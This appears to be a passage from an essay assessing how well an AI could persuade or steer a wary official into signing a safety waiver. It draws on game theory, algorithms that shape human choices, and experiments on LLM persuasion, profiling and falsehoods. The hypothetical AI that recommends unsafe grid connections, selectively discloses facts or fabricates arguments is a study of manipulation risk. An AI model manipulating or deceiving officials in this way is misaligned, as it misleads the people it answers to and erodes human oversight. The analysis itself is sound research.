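|---|---|---|
| AI sends a summary | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| AI sends all the data | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The AI does better with a summary whatever the official does. An official who realises this will check, and the AI gets 2. But if the AI can visibly commit itself to sending all the data, the official does better to rely on it, and the AI gets 3. It can do better still by committing to a 50% chance of sending all the data. The official then does equally well by checking or relying, and if the official relies, the AI gets 3.5 on average. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

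Now suppose the AI doesn't know the official's payoffs, only that the official will rely on it if the chance of full data is high enough. It can find the lowest chance that is enough by halving the range it could be in each week. It first commits to a 50% chance, then to 25% if the official relied on it or 75% if the official checked, and so on. After seven weeks it knows this threshold to within one percentage point, without learning the reason for it.

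Letchford and colleagues extended this to games with more options. The possible commitments divide into regions, one for each response the follower might give. Their algorithm tries random commitments until it has seen every response whose region is not too small, then finds the boundaries by halving. Once the leader knows the boundaries, a standard calculation gives the best commitment. If the leader has *m* options and the follower has *n*, the number of rounds is of the order of

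*F* × *n* × log *n* + *m* × *n*² × *L*,

where *L* is the number of binary digits needed to write down the solution exactly and 1/*F* is the share of all commitments in the smallest region that matters. *F* can be the expensive part. If the follower gives a certain response to only one commitment in a million, the leader needs about a million random tries to see it.

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that doesn't need the random search. If an undiscovered response is the follower's best one anywhere, it must be the best one at some corner of the regions mapped so far, so the leader can test the corners. There are at most *n* × (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! × *n*!) of them.

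| AI's options (*m*) | Official's options (*n*) | Corners to test, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 132 |
| 100 | 2 | 10,302 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,847,560 |

These are upper limits, and many games need far fewer rounds. But Peng and colleagues also proved that when both players have many options, some games require a number of rounds that grows exponentially, whatever algorithm the leader uses. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) found in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* that the 2019 algorithm could fail even when its assumptions held, and could need exponentially many rounds if the leader's commitments were specified too finely. Their corrected version fixes both problems, but it still needs exponentially many rounds in the hard games Peng and colleagues identified. So when the official has few options, an AI that doesn't know the official's preferences can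 make up for it by observing responses over a reasonable number of rounds. Even then, an AI choosing among mixtures of 100 arguments might need thousands of rounds.

### What the follower has to be like

The guarantees assume that the follower doesn't try to mislead the leader. Letchford and colleagues assume either that a new follower with the same preferences arrives every round, or that the follower thinks only about the current round. Neither assumption holds for an official who deals with the AI every week.

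In the example, an official whose real tipping point is 50% could pretend it is 90% by checking whenever the chance of full data is below 90%. Over the seven weeks of the search, this official earns about 1 point less than an honest one. The AI learns the false preference and settles on a 91% chance of sending all the data. The official then earns about 0.4 points more each week than an honest one, which makes up for the earlier loss within three weeks.

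The guarantees also assume that the follower always picks the best response, which people don't. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) extends the method to followers whose responses are only approximately best. The inconsistency that makes a person hard to predict can even make their preferences easier to learn. Peng and colleagues describe a 2016 result for security games, in which a defender tries to learn an attacker's preferences. If the attacker sometimes errs, the defender can learn those preferences accurately by repeating three sufficiently different strategies. Repetition helps because an inconsistent attacker's choices vary, and how often each one occurs shows how attractive it is, whereas a perfectly rational attacker would respond to the same strategy the same way every time.

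Learning can't get a follower to choose an option that is worse for them no matter what the leader does. If, under every commitment the AI could make, the official would rather refuse the waiver than sign it, the AI will learn that it can't get the signature by making commitments.

### Choosing what someone learns

A persuader with nothing to offer may still control information. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a model the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender influences a receiver only by choosing what the receiver learns.

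Suppose 30% of early grid connections are safe, and that the official knows this and will sign a waiver if the connection is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without more information, the official always refuses. If the AI always reported the truth, the official would sign 30% of the time. The AI can instead commit to a rule, which the official knows, of recommending a signature for every safe connection and for three in seven of the unsafe ones. It recommends signing in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those connections are safe, which is just enough for the official to sign. The AI gets twice as many signatures as it would by always reporting the truth, even though the official judges the odds correctly every time.

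If the official needs a probability *t* of safety, the best rule gets a signature in 0.3/*t* of cases, as long as *t* is above 0.3. Knowing *t* therefore helps the AI, but underestimating it loses far more signatures than overestimating it. If the AI assumes 50% and the official needs 60%, it gets no signatures, because its recommendation is never convincing enough. If it assumes 60% and the official needs only 50%, it gets signatures in 50% of cases instead of 60%. An AI that is unsure of *t* can assume a somewhat higher value and lose few signatures.

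A receiver with other sources of information is harder to persuade. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies receivers who also get information that the sender can neither see nor control. Suppose the official asks a colleague who judges safety correctly 80% of the time. A recommendation that leaves the official exactly 50% confident of safety now fails whenever the colleague is discouraging, and signatures fall from 60% to 30%. The AI would have done better by saying nothing, because the official would then have signed whenever the colleague was encouraging, which is 38% of the time.

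### Persuading an unknown receiver repeatedly

In 2020, Matteo Castiglioni and three co-authors introduced a version in which the sender faces a receiver of unknown type in every round. According to *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024), the sender in their model knows every type of receiver it might meet, the preferences of each type, and how likely each state of the world is. It doesn't know which type it will face next, and an adversary may choose the types to make its task as hard as possible.

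Researchers measure the sender's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less it earns over all the rounds than the best single reporting rule would have. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) shows that regret can be held to growth proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, apart from slowly growing factors, and that no method can do fundamentally better. If a signature is worth 1 and we ignore the constants, the sender loses about 10 signatures over 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 100 signatures over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. Cutting the average loss to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

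These guarantees concern an average over many rounds, so with a single attempt the same formula allows the sender to lose the whole value of the signature. The leader-follower results have the same limitation, since they guarantee a good commitment only after the search is over. A sender with low regret may still fail, because even the best single rule may persuade few people. The models also assume that after a failed attempt the sender loses only that round, whereas an official who takes offence may end the contact.

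Later work assumes that the sender knows less at the start. According to *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, Zu and others in 2021 assumed that the sender knows the receiver's preferences but not how likely each state of the world is. The later paper assumes that the sender knows neither, and the sender's average loss still shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Groups are harder to steer than individuals. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who has to influence several receivers of unknown type. It shows that no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best rule's performance when each extra supporter is worth more to the sender than the last, or when only the number of supporters matters. A waiver that needs five signatures is an example of both. If each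 extra supporter is worth less than the last, a practical algorithm can approach about 63% of the best rule's performance. More rounds would not remove the obstacle, because it is computing time rather than ignorance of the receivers.

### An algorithm that practised on a model of people

The theory deals with idealised receivers. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether an algorithm could steer real people. They first trained a small neural network, with at most ten memory units, to predict how people choose in a simple game. A second program, the adversary, then learned to push this network towards a chosen behaviour by playing simulated games against it, because practising on people would have taken far too many games. The adversary then played against people whom neither program had encountered.

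In one task, players chose 100 times between two squares on a screen and earned a cent whenever their choice paid off. The adversary decided which choices would pay, and tried to make the player prefer one particular square. It had to assign 25 rewards to each square. The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The adversary mostly assigned the target's rewards to turns when the player was likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square.

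The adversary succeeded with no prior information about the individual. It relied on a model of people in general, trained on 484 earlier players, and on feedback from the current player. After each choice, the network updated its estimate of what the player would do next, and the adversary placed the next rewards accordingly. The network did predict the individual, but only one choice ahead and only from what the player had just done.

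The general model mattered a great deal. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm. It steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but managed only 58% in simulations against their network model of people. The adversary trained on the model of people did about as poorly against the standard algorithm, at 55%. Both adversaries saw every choice their opponents made, but this feedback did not make up for training on the wrong kind of opponent, at least for adversaries that stopped learning before the game began.

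Another task tested a scripted plan. Players had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could choose only when the rarer symbol appeared and received no information about the player's responses. It placed more of these symbols towards the end, when people in the earlier data made more mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. A script can therefore work without predicting the individual if people tend to make mistakes at the same points, though here it added about two errors per person.

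In the third task, the player could invest up to 20 units of money in each of ten rounds. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When trained to maximise its own earnings, the adversary returned a lot at first, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner who returned random amounts. When trained to equalise earnings instead, it reduced the gap between the two players. In both cases it adjusted to each player's investments, so it again relied on feedback guided by a general model.

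### The choice engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice could influence people better than psychological rules of thumb. They later ran it with the psychologist Ori Plonsky. The task had 100 choices and 25 rewards for each option, and was almost the same as the one with two squares.

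Competitors could submit fixed schedules or algorithms that adapted to the player's choices, and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people. Technion UK (2025), which raises support for the Israeli university involved, reports that the most effective schedule used a computational model called CATIE. That can only be true of the fixed schedules, because Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that both of their adaptive entries beat all the others.

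The RaCaS algorithm was based on a hunch that people are drawn to regular patterns. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player came back. The other option's rewards mostly appeared when the player was unlikely to choose it, or near the end. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time and earned about as much as they would have by clicking at random.

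RaCaS had no statistical model of the player, and its only forecast was that someone following the pattern would continue. Yet its result was almost the same as that of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which estimated every next choice. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants, but it suggests that a good general idea about people, combined with simple feedback, can do as well as a trained predictor in this task.

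It is harder to tell how much feedback contributed. *Behind RaCaS*, the winners' account of the competition, reports that their best fixed schedule produced a preference of about 64%, statistically tied with the winning fixed schedule. That schedule also relied on intuition about people, such as that they rarely switch right after a reward. So general knowledge alone moved players about 14 points from an even split, and RaCaS, the adaptive algorithm, added about 6 more. But RaCaS also used a different psychological idea from the fixed schedule, and other adaptive entries did worse, so the 6 points may not all be due to feedback.

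### From averages to one person

Players also varied widely around this average. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of 1.16, which is the average shift divided by the typical spread between individuals. A shift of 19.8 points therefore implies a spread of about 17 points. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about one player in eight chose the target less than half the time. Even with a typical player, an AI that needed one particular click would fail about 30% of the time.

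It would also need earlier clicks that it could learn from and influence. Players discover the rewards only by choosing, so no reward schedule can affect their first choice. If the game had lasted one round, no algorithm in the competition would have done better than chance.

The players also had no reason to prefer either option at the start, and a wrong choice cost them a cent at most. The algorithm controlled everything they could learn about the two options. The official leans towards refusing, has a career at stake and can ask a colleague. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to more complex settings. They cite a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, that found an average effect size of only 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

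## Whether persuaders succeed by understanding the person

The algorithms that drew players towards one square used only clicks as data. An AI that exchanges messages with the official can also ask what the official knows and wants, and choose its arguments accordingly. Psychologists call the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes and wants *theory of mind*. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking. A child passes by correctly predicting that Sally will look in the basket, and doesn't have to influence her. *Planning theory of mind* means using this ability to decide what to say or do to change someone's mind.

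If persuaders succeed mainly through planning theory of mind, an AI needs to understand the official well even when it can adjust after each reply. If they succeed without it, the AI needs to know much less about the official than either side of the debate tends to assume.

### A game of selective disclosure

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called MindGames to test whether persuaders succeed by understanding the person. A persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals, each of which affects three things. In one version the topic is AI policy, and the proposals raise or lower the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five and, based on those, prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want.

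The persuader can't win by telling the target everything, because the researchers built each game so that a fully informed target would choose a third proposal, which the persuader doesn't want. The target switches to the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn the facts that favour the third. Suppose the persuader wants A and the target leans towards C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe. If it also reveals that B speeds up development and raises public trust, the target chooses B.

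The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the *revealed* version of the game, but has to find this out in the *hidden* version.

The first experiment used a bot as the target. It answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but volunteered nothing, and it changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better for it. Flattery and emotional appeals had no effect on it. Of the nine facts a persuader could reveal, two are necessary for success and two prevent it. A persuader who picks six facts at random, allowing repeats, has a (7/9)⁶, or 22%, chance of avoiding both harmful facts. If it avoids them, it has a 34% chance of having picked both necessary ones. It therefore succeeds about 7.5% of the time, and no other number of random picks gives a higher chance.

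When the bot's mind was hidden, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded in 6% of games and human persuaders in 29%. When the persuaders could see the bot's mind, o3 succeeded in 65% and the humans in 22%. In the hidden version, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while the humans revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. Picking five facts at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so o3 did no better than if it had ignored the bot's answers. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, the paper that introduced the game, reported the same pattern with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model.

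The game requires players to find out what the target thinks, then work out which facts will persuade the target given those views. o3 was much worse than people at the first skill and much better at the second. Moore and colleagues caution that its failure might come from weak planning over several messages, or from trouble with a partner that volunteers nothing, rather than from a lack of understanding. The model dates from April 2025, so its weakness is a poor guide to later systems.

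Once the persuader has revealed a fact that favours the third proposal, the persuader can't take it back. Feedback that arrives after this mistake is useless, as it was with an official who breaks off contact. But the persuader didn't need to predict the bot either, because the bot would honestly answer any question, and the winning method was to ask questions before revealing facts.

### People instead of a bot

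In the second experiment, people took the bot's place. The researchers told them what to value and paid them for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the third experiment, the targets acted on their own preferences, which the researchers had measured with a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Target's mind | o3 | Human persuaders |
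|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% (about 200) | 29% (about 200) |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% (about 200) | 22% (about 200) |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

With human targets, o3 no longer did worse than people in the hidden versions. Its leads in those versions (51% against 34% and 43% against 37%) are small enough to be chance, but its leads in the revealed versions are not. o3 also almost stopped asking questions. In the hidden version with assigned values, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and still persuaded about half of its targets.

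Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden version with assigned values, it would have sided with the persuader in 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. Presenting the right combination of facts therefore explains almost none of the persuaders' success. The researchers suggest several other sources. People often mentioned what they cared about without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first preference, whereas people could go along with the persuader. In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what a target valued. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

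In the second experiment, the targets' choices served their assigned values as well as the bot's choices would have in 81% of games, and better in the other 19%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people are easier to persuade than a bot that considers only facts, but weak evidence that a persuader can push them into choices that are bad for them.

The 7.5% baseline makes the success rates look more impressive than they should, because it applies to the bot, not to human targets. Every human target in the results started with a proposal the persuader didn't want, so a target who switched to one of the other two at random would have chosen the persuader's preferred proposal half the time. The experiments had no group of targets who talked to nobody, so we can't tell how many would have switched anyway. The comparisons between o3 and human persuaders don't have this problem.

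### What it is worth to know someone's mind

o3 could persuade people without working out what they thought, but it may have done far better when it was told. With people's real preferences, its success rose from 10 games out of 23 to 17 out of 18. A change of this size in the official's case would turn an attempt that usually fails into one that nearly always works.

The samples are small. The results are consistent with a true success rate of about 26% to 63% in the hidden version and about 74% to 99% in the revealed one. These ranges assume the games were independent, which isn't quite true because some people played several. The other comparisons give less support. With assigned values, o3's success rate rose only from 51% to 66% when it could see the target's mind, which could be due to chance. The human persuaders' rate rose from 34% to 35% with assigned values and from 37% to 54% with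 real ones, and neither rise was statistically significant.

The result also depends on which games the researchers counted. They excluded 224 of the 370 completed games with real preferences because the target's first choice wasn't the one implied by the target's survey answers. When the researchers relaxed this rule, o3's gain from being shown the target's mental state was no longer statistically significant, but its lead over human persuaders in the revealed version was significant. The 94% therefore applies to people whose first choices matched their stated preferences.

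The discarded games are evidence about how well people's answers predict their choices. A forecaster who knew a person's answers about the three things at stake, and assumed the person would act on them, would have predicted the first choice correctly in about 39% of games, compared with 33% by guessing. Some of the mismatch between answers and choices probably reflects careless answers or a confusing game, because half of the targets also chose wrongly when the researchers told them what to value and paid them to choose correctly.

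Knowing the target's mind helps in MindGames partly because the persuader controls what the target learns and can choose which facts to reveal. That advantage shrinks when the target has other sources of information, as the official does.

### Tailoring arguments to personal data

Experiments on *personalization*, or tailoring a message to data about the individual, are much larger and find much smaller gains. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed a position with a model that was trying to persuade them, and the researchers measured the shift in agreement in percentage points, as in the contests with champion debaters.

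The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, the model received the participant's starting rating and written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on past conversations that included this information along with details such as age, gender, education and party. The third used the same data to help choose each reply. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalization made it roughly 5% more effective.

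Approaches that depend on understanding the listener also did badly. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Two of these were *deep canvassing* and *moral reframing*. Deep canvassing means asking about a person's views and listening before offering any argument. Moral reframing means presenting a position in terms of the audience's core values. Both moved people less than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

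The gain from personalization may be small because people respond to much the same arguments, which leaves little to tailor. Alternatively, people may respond to different arguments, and the models can't predict who will respond to which.

A simple calculation shows why the average can't settle this. Suppose that an AI has two messages that work equally well on average, but that some people respond more to one and some to the other. Let *s* be the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between the two effects, and let *r* be the correlation between the AI's forecast of that difference and the truth. If both follow bell curves, choosing a message for each person gains about

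0.4 × *r* × *s*

points over sending everyone the same one. If people differ a great deal, with *s* at 5 points, and the AI forecasts about as badly as the digital twins did on questionnaires, with *r* at 0.2, the gain is 0.4 points. If people hardly differ, with *s* at 1 point, and the AI forecasts perfectly, the gain is also 0.4 points.

Both are close to the 0.43 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. But in the first case, a superintelligence with perfect knowledge of each person would raise the gain to 2 points, and more if it had many messages to choose from. In the second case, it could do no better than the models in the experiment.

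MindGames suggests that the first case can occur, at least where the right message differs from person to person, as the researchers designed it to in their game. In the revealed version, the persuader could also see what the target wanted from the decision and which facts the target lacked. This information is more useful than a person's age, party and general opinion, which are only loosely related to which argument will work on them.

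### A forecast of people in general

Hackenburg and colleagues increased persuasion more with another kind of prediction. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to forecast how far a participant's view would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the best forecast. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of a much larger commercial model.

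The forecaster learned from thousands of other people, so it mainly predicted how people in general respond. It also read what the participant had already written and could choose its reply accordingly. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary similarly combined a general model with feedback to steer players' clicks. Neither system needed prior data about the individual. When the researchers gave the forecaster personal data, the extra gain was at most 1 point, as it was for all their personalization methods.

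For commercial models, choosing replies this way added only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which leaves the forecaster less to choose between. Forecasting what will work helps only if the persuader has several different things it could say, which is another example of the law of requisite variety.

### Conversation and the single message

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversation with a 200-word persuasive message. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading its message, a gain of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. Both effects rose from about 7 points to more than 10. At first sight, this looks like good evidence for feedback steering.

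Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such gain. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to move participants away from their starting position in one of four ways:

- a single message, the same in kind for everyone
- a single message tailored to the participant's background, such as age, religion, income and party
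- a conversation of six turns in which the model argued its case
- a conversation of six turns in the style of *motivational interviewing*, in which the model offered no arguments and helped participants find their own reasons to change.

The first three approaches did about equally well, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected each approach to work better than the one before. The shifts averaged about 2.5 to 4 points. The model had the participant's background data in both kinds of conversation, so even tailoring and interaction together brought no clear gain over a generic message.

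The two studies' findings on tailoring are compatible. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between approaches only if it was larger than about 1.5 to 2 points, and a gain of 0.43 points is well below that. The same limit may explain part of the disagreement about conversation, since a gain of 41% to 52% on a shift of 2.5 to 4 points is only 1 to 2 points. But the single messages sometimes did better than the conversations, so a small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

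The studies also used different models and topics. Tadepalli cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, in which most of the variation between results came from the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. GPT-4 was older than the models Hackenburg and colleagues compared, and Americans may have heard most of the arguments about immigration before. The difference in starting positions probably doesn't explain the result. Argyle and colleagues gave nearly everyone arguments against their own view, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the people who began opposed moved further than the average participant.

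The most interesting difference is in what the conversations contained. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of engaging with an argument, so they tried to keep the argument the same in single messages and conversations. When they had a model summarise the core argument each participant received, the summaries overlapped heavily between the two formats. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most, while Hackenburg and colleagues' lasted nine minutes on average, and many of the models in the latter study had instructions to supply facts and evidence. If conversation helps mainly by leaving room for more arguments, Argyle and colleagues' design would have removed most of the benefit.

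### What an AI could find out about the official

Argyle and colleagues allow that some hard-to-obtain information might make tailoring more effective. AI systems are getting better at obtaining such information. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can search online. It answered intrusive questions about volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and typically guessed that each had taken about 30 hours of human work. In one dossier, the agent exposed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships, and in another it worked out a home address from a family's email domain name.

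An AI could therefore know a great deal about the official before writing the first message. But the experiment measured the dossiers' accuracy, not whether they would help anyone persuade the people they described. A secret is most obviously useful for a threat, which would be coercion. To use it for persuasion, the AI would have to infer how the official feels about it.

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that records are enough for that. The researchers had ten language models infer the mental states of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour from private Instagram messages the adolescents had donated. They then compared the inferences with the adolescents' self-reports. The models were better at inferring states that others could observe than at inferring the adolescents' own view of their lives, such as how much support they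 felt they had. Similarly, a dossier might show that the official once approved a plant that later failed, but not whether the official still feels guilty about it.

That second kind of fact is closer to what helped o3 in the revealed games, and the official may disclose it in conversation, as the human targets in MindGames often did unprompted. A regulator who suspects a sales pitch may volunteer nothing, like the bot, or may lie, which the bot never did. Moore and colleagues predict that human persuaders would do better than models like o3 with people who think carefully about each argument, but they have not tested this.

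### Adjustment or more material

In a conversation, a persuader can adjust to the person and also has more room to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations of about seven turns with messages of 200 words, which contain far less. The 41% to 52% gain in persuasion from conversation could therefore come from either the adjustment or the additional argument.

Several results support the second explanation. Personal data added little, and listening first made the models less persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traced AI's advantage over skilled humans to how much information it could supply quickly. In that study, coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

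MindGames provides the best evidence that persuaders succeed by fitting the message to the person. With people's real preferences, o3 revealed about five facts per game whether or not it was shown the target's state of mind, so its rise from 43% to 94%, if real, came from which facts it chose or how it presented them. That result is fragile, which matters because no other experiment in this group shows so large a benefit from fitting the message.

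A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would give each participant the messages that an AI had written in conversation with somebody else, on the same issue and at the same length. Because the messages would not adjust to the participant's replies, the test would compare a scripted plan with feedback steering while holding the amount of pressure equal.

If people are persuaded by receiving more material, one long, well-argued memo on Monday would be as likely to get the waiver signed as a week of correspondence. The AI would need neither a forecast of the official nor any replies, and its success would depend on how strong a case it could make or fabricate. If people are persuaded by arguments adjusted to their replies, the AI needs the official to keep answering, and an official who replies only "received, thank you" gives it almost nothing to adjust to.

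## How far and how lastingly AI conversation moves people

Experimenters can measure how far an AI moves people and how long the effect lasts, whether it persuades by adjusting to the person or by supplying more material. The strongest results so far come from Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, in which their AI systems beat champion debaters. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

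### The contest with expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

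The human persuaders were skilled and had a financial incentive to do well. One group had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The best performers won up to £1,000.

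| Persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The rows do not all add up to 13.9 because the estimates combine different sets of experiments.

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

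Individual persuaders also differed little from one another. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, and the typical spread between persuaders of the same kind was about 0.7 points. This weakens Scott Alexander's argument about charisma, which starts from the wide gap between Bill Clinton and most other people. That gap nearly disappears in text chats between strangers about policy. The AI still did better than everyone, so it was possible to persuade more effectively than the humans did, but the AI's lead did not come from charm.

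### More claims, true or false

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The conversations had as many turns as before, but the AI made about 12 checkable claims in each instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

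Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. But six replies of 294 words each already come to about 1,800 words, which take around seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed, or half of a 14-minute conversation. A faster writer could therefore fit in perhaps one more doubling, worth roughly 2.6 points at the same rate, before the person ran out of time to read. To gain more than that, a superintelligence would have to choose better claims or get people to talk for longer.

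The estimate is rough because the researchers changed length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims on its own. Other evidence suggests that persuasion does not depend on volume alone. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Some of the models received Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to supply information. In the first of two experiments, this instruction did no better overall than a plain instruction to persuade, and with GPT-4.1 it cut the rise in support from 17.1 points to 12.7.

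Chen, Kalla and Le also compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement tested in an earlier study. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the AI again had more space to present its arguments.

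In the expert contests, a false claim was about as persuasive as a true one. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked language models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and allowed the models to lie. The models could substantially raise average belief as well as lower it. When the researchers told them to use only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting the theories. Their success at promoting them therefore depended largely on falsehoods, which the nearly 4,000 participants did not reliably recognize. These participants were undecided, however, and faced no consequences for being wrong. A wary official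 who could be blamed for a bad decision might check the claims.

### What the averages mean for one official

The AI persuaded 48% of people who began opposed to a position, the best result in the contest, while the groups of human persuaders persuaded 24% to 34%. Even so, about half of the AI's opponents did not change sides.

People can also count as converted after a small shift, since moving from 45 to 55 counts the same as moving from 5 to 95. An official who starts at 10 would have to move 40 points to reach the middle of the scale, about three times the average shift.

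The result supports the weak steerability claim much better than the strong one. If an AI had an independent 48% chance of converting each of five officials, it would have a 96% chance of converting at least one but less than a 3% chance of converting all five.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinion. They gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers ask them to donate it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

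Most of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts rather than more donors. The average gift among donors was about 13 pence higher with the AI, while the share of participants who donated anything was only 6 percentage points higher. Larger gifts help a charity as much as more donors do, but an official either signs a waiver or doesn't. The 6-point difference is therefore the closer guide to that kind of decision, though participants were deciding about at most £1.

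Changing what people do may also take different methods from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, measured both and found sizeable effects on actions such as signing petitions. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour, and giving people a lot of information worked less well for changing actions than for changing opinions. The official's AI might win the argument about grid capacity with 37 claims and still need another method to get the form signed.

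Strong loyalties are harder to shift than views on policy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris to people who supported the other candidate. On average, participants moved a few points towards the opposing candidate, but they seldom changed how they planned to vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, whose own experiments found no clear gain from conversation, told the magazine that the chatbot made people feel warmer towards the opponent without changing their view of their own candidate.

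### How the effect fades

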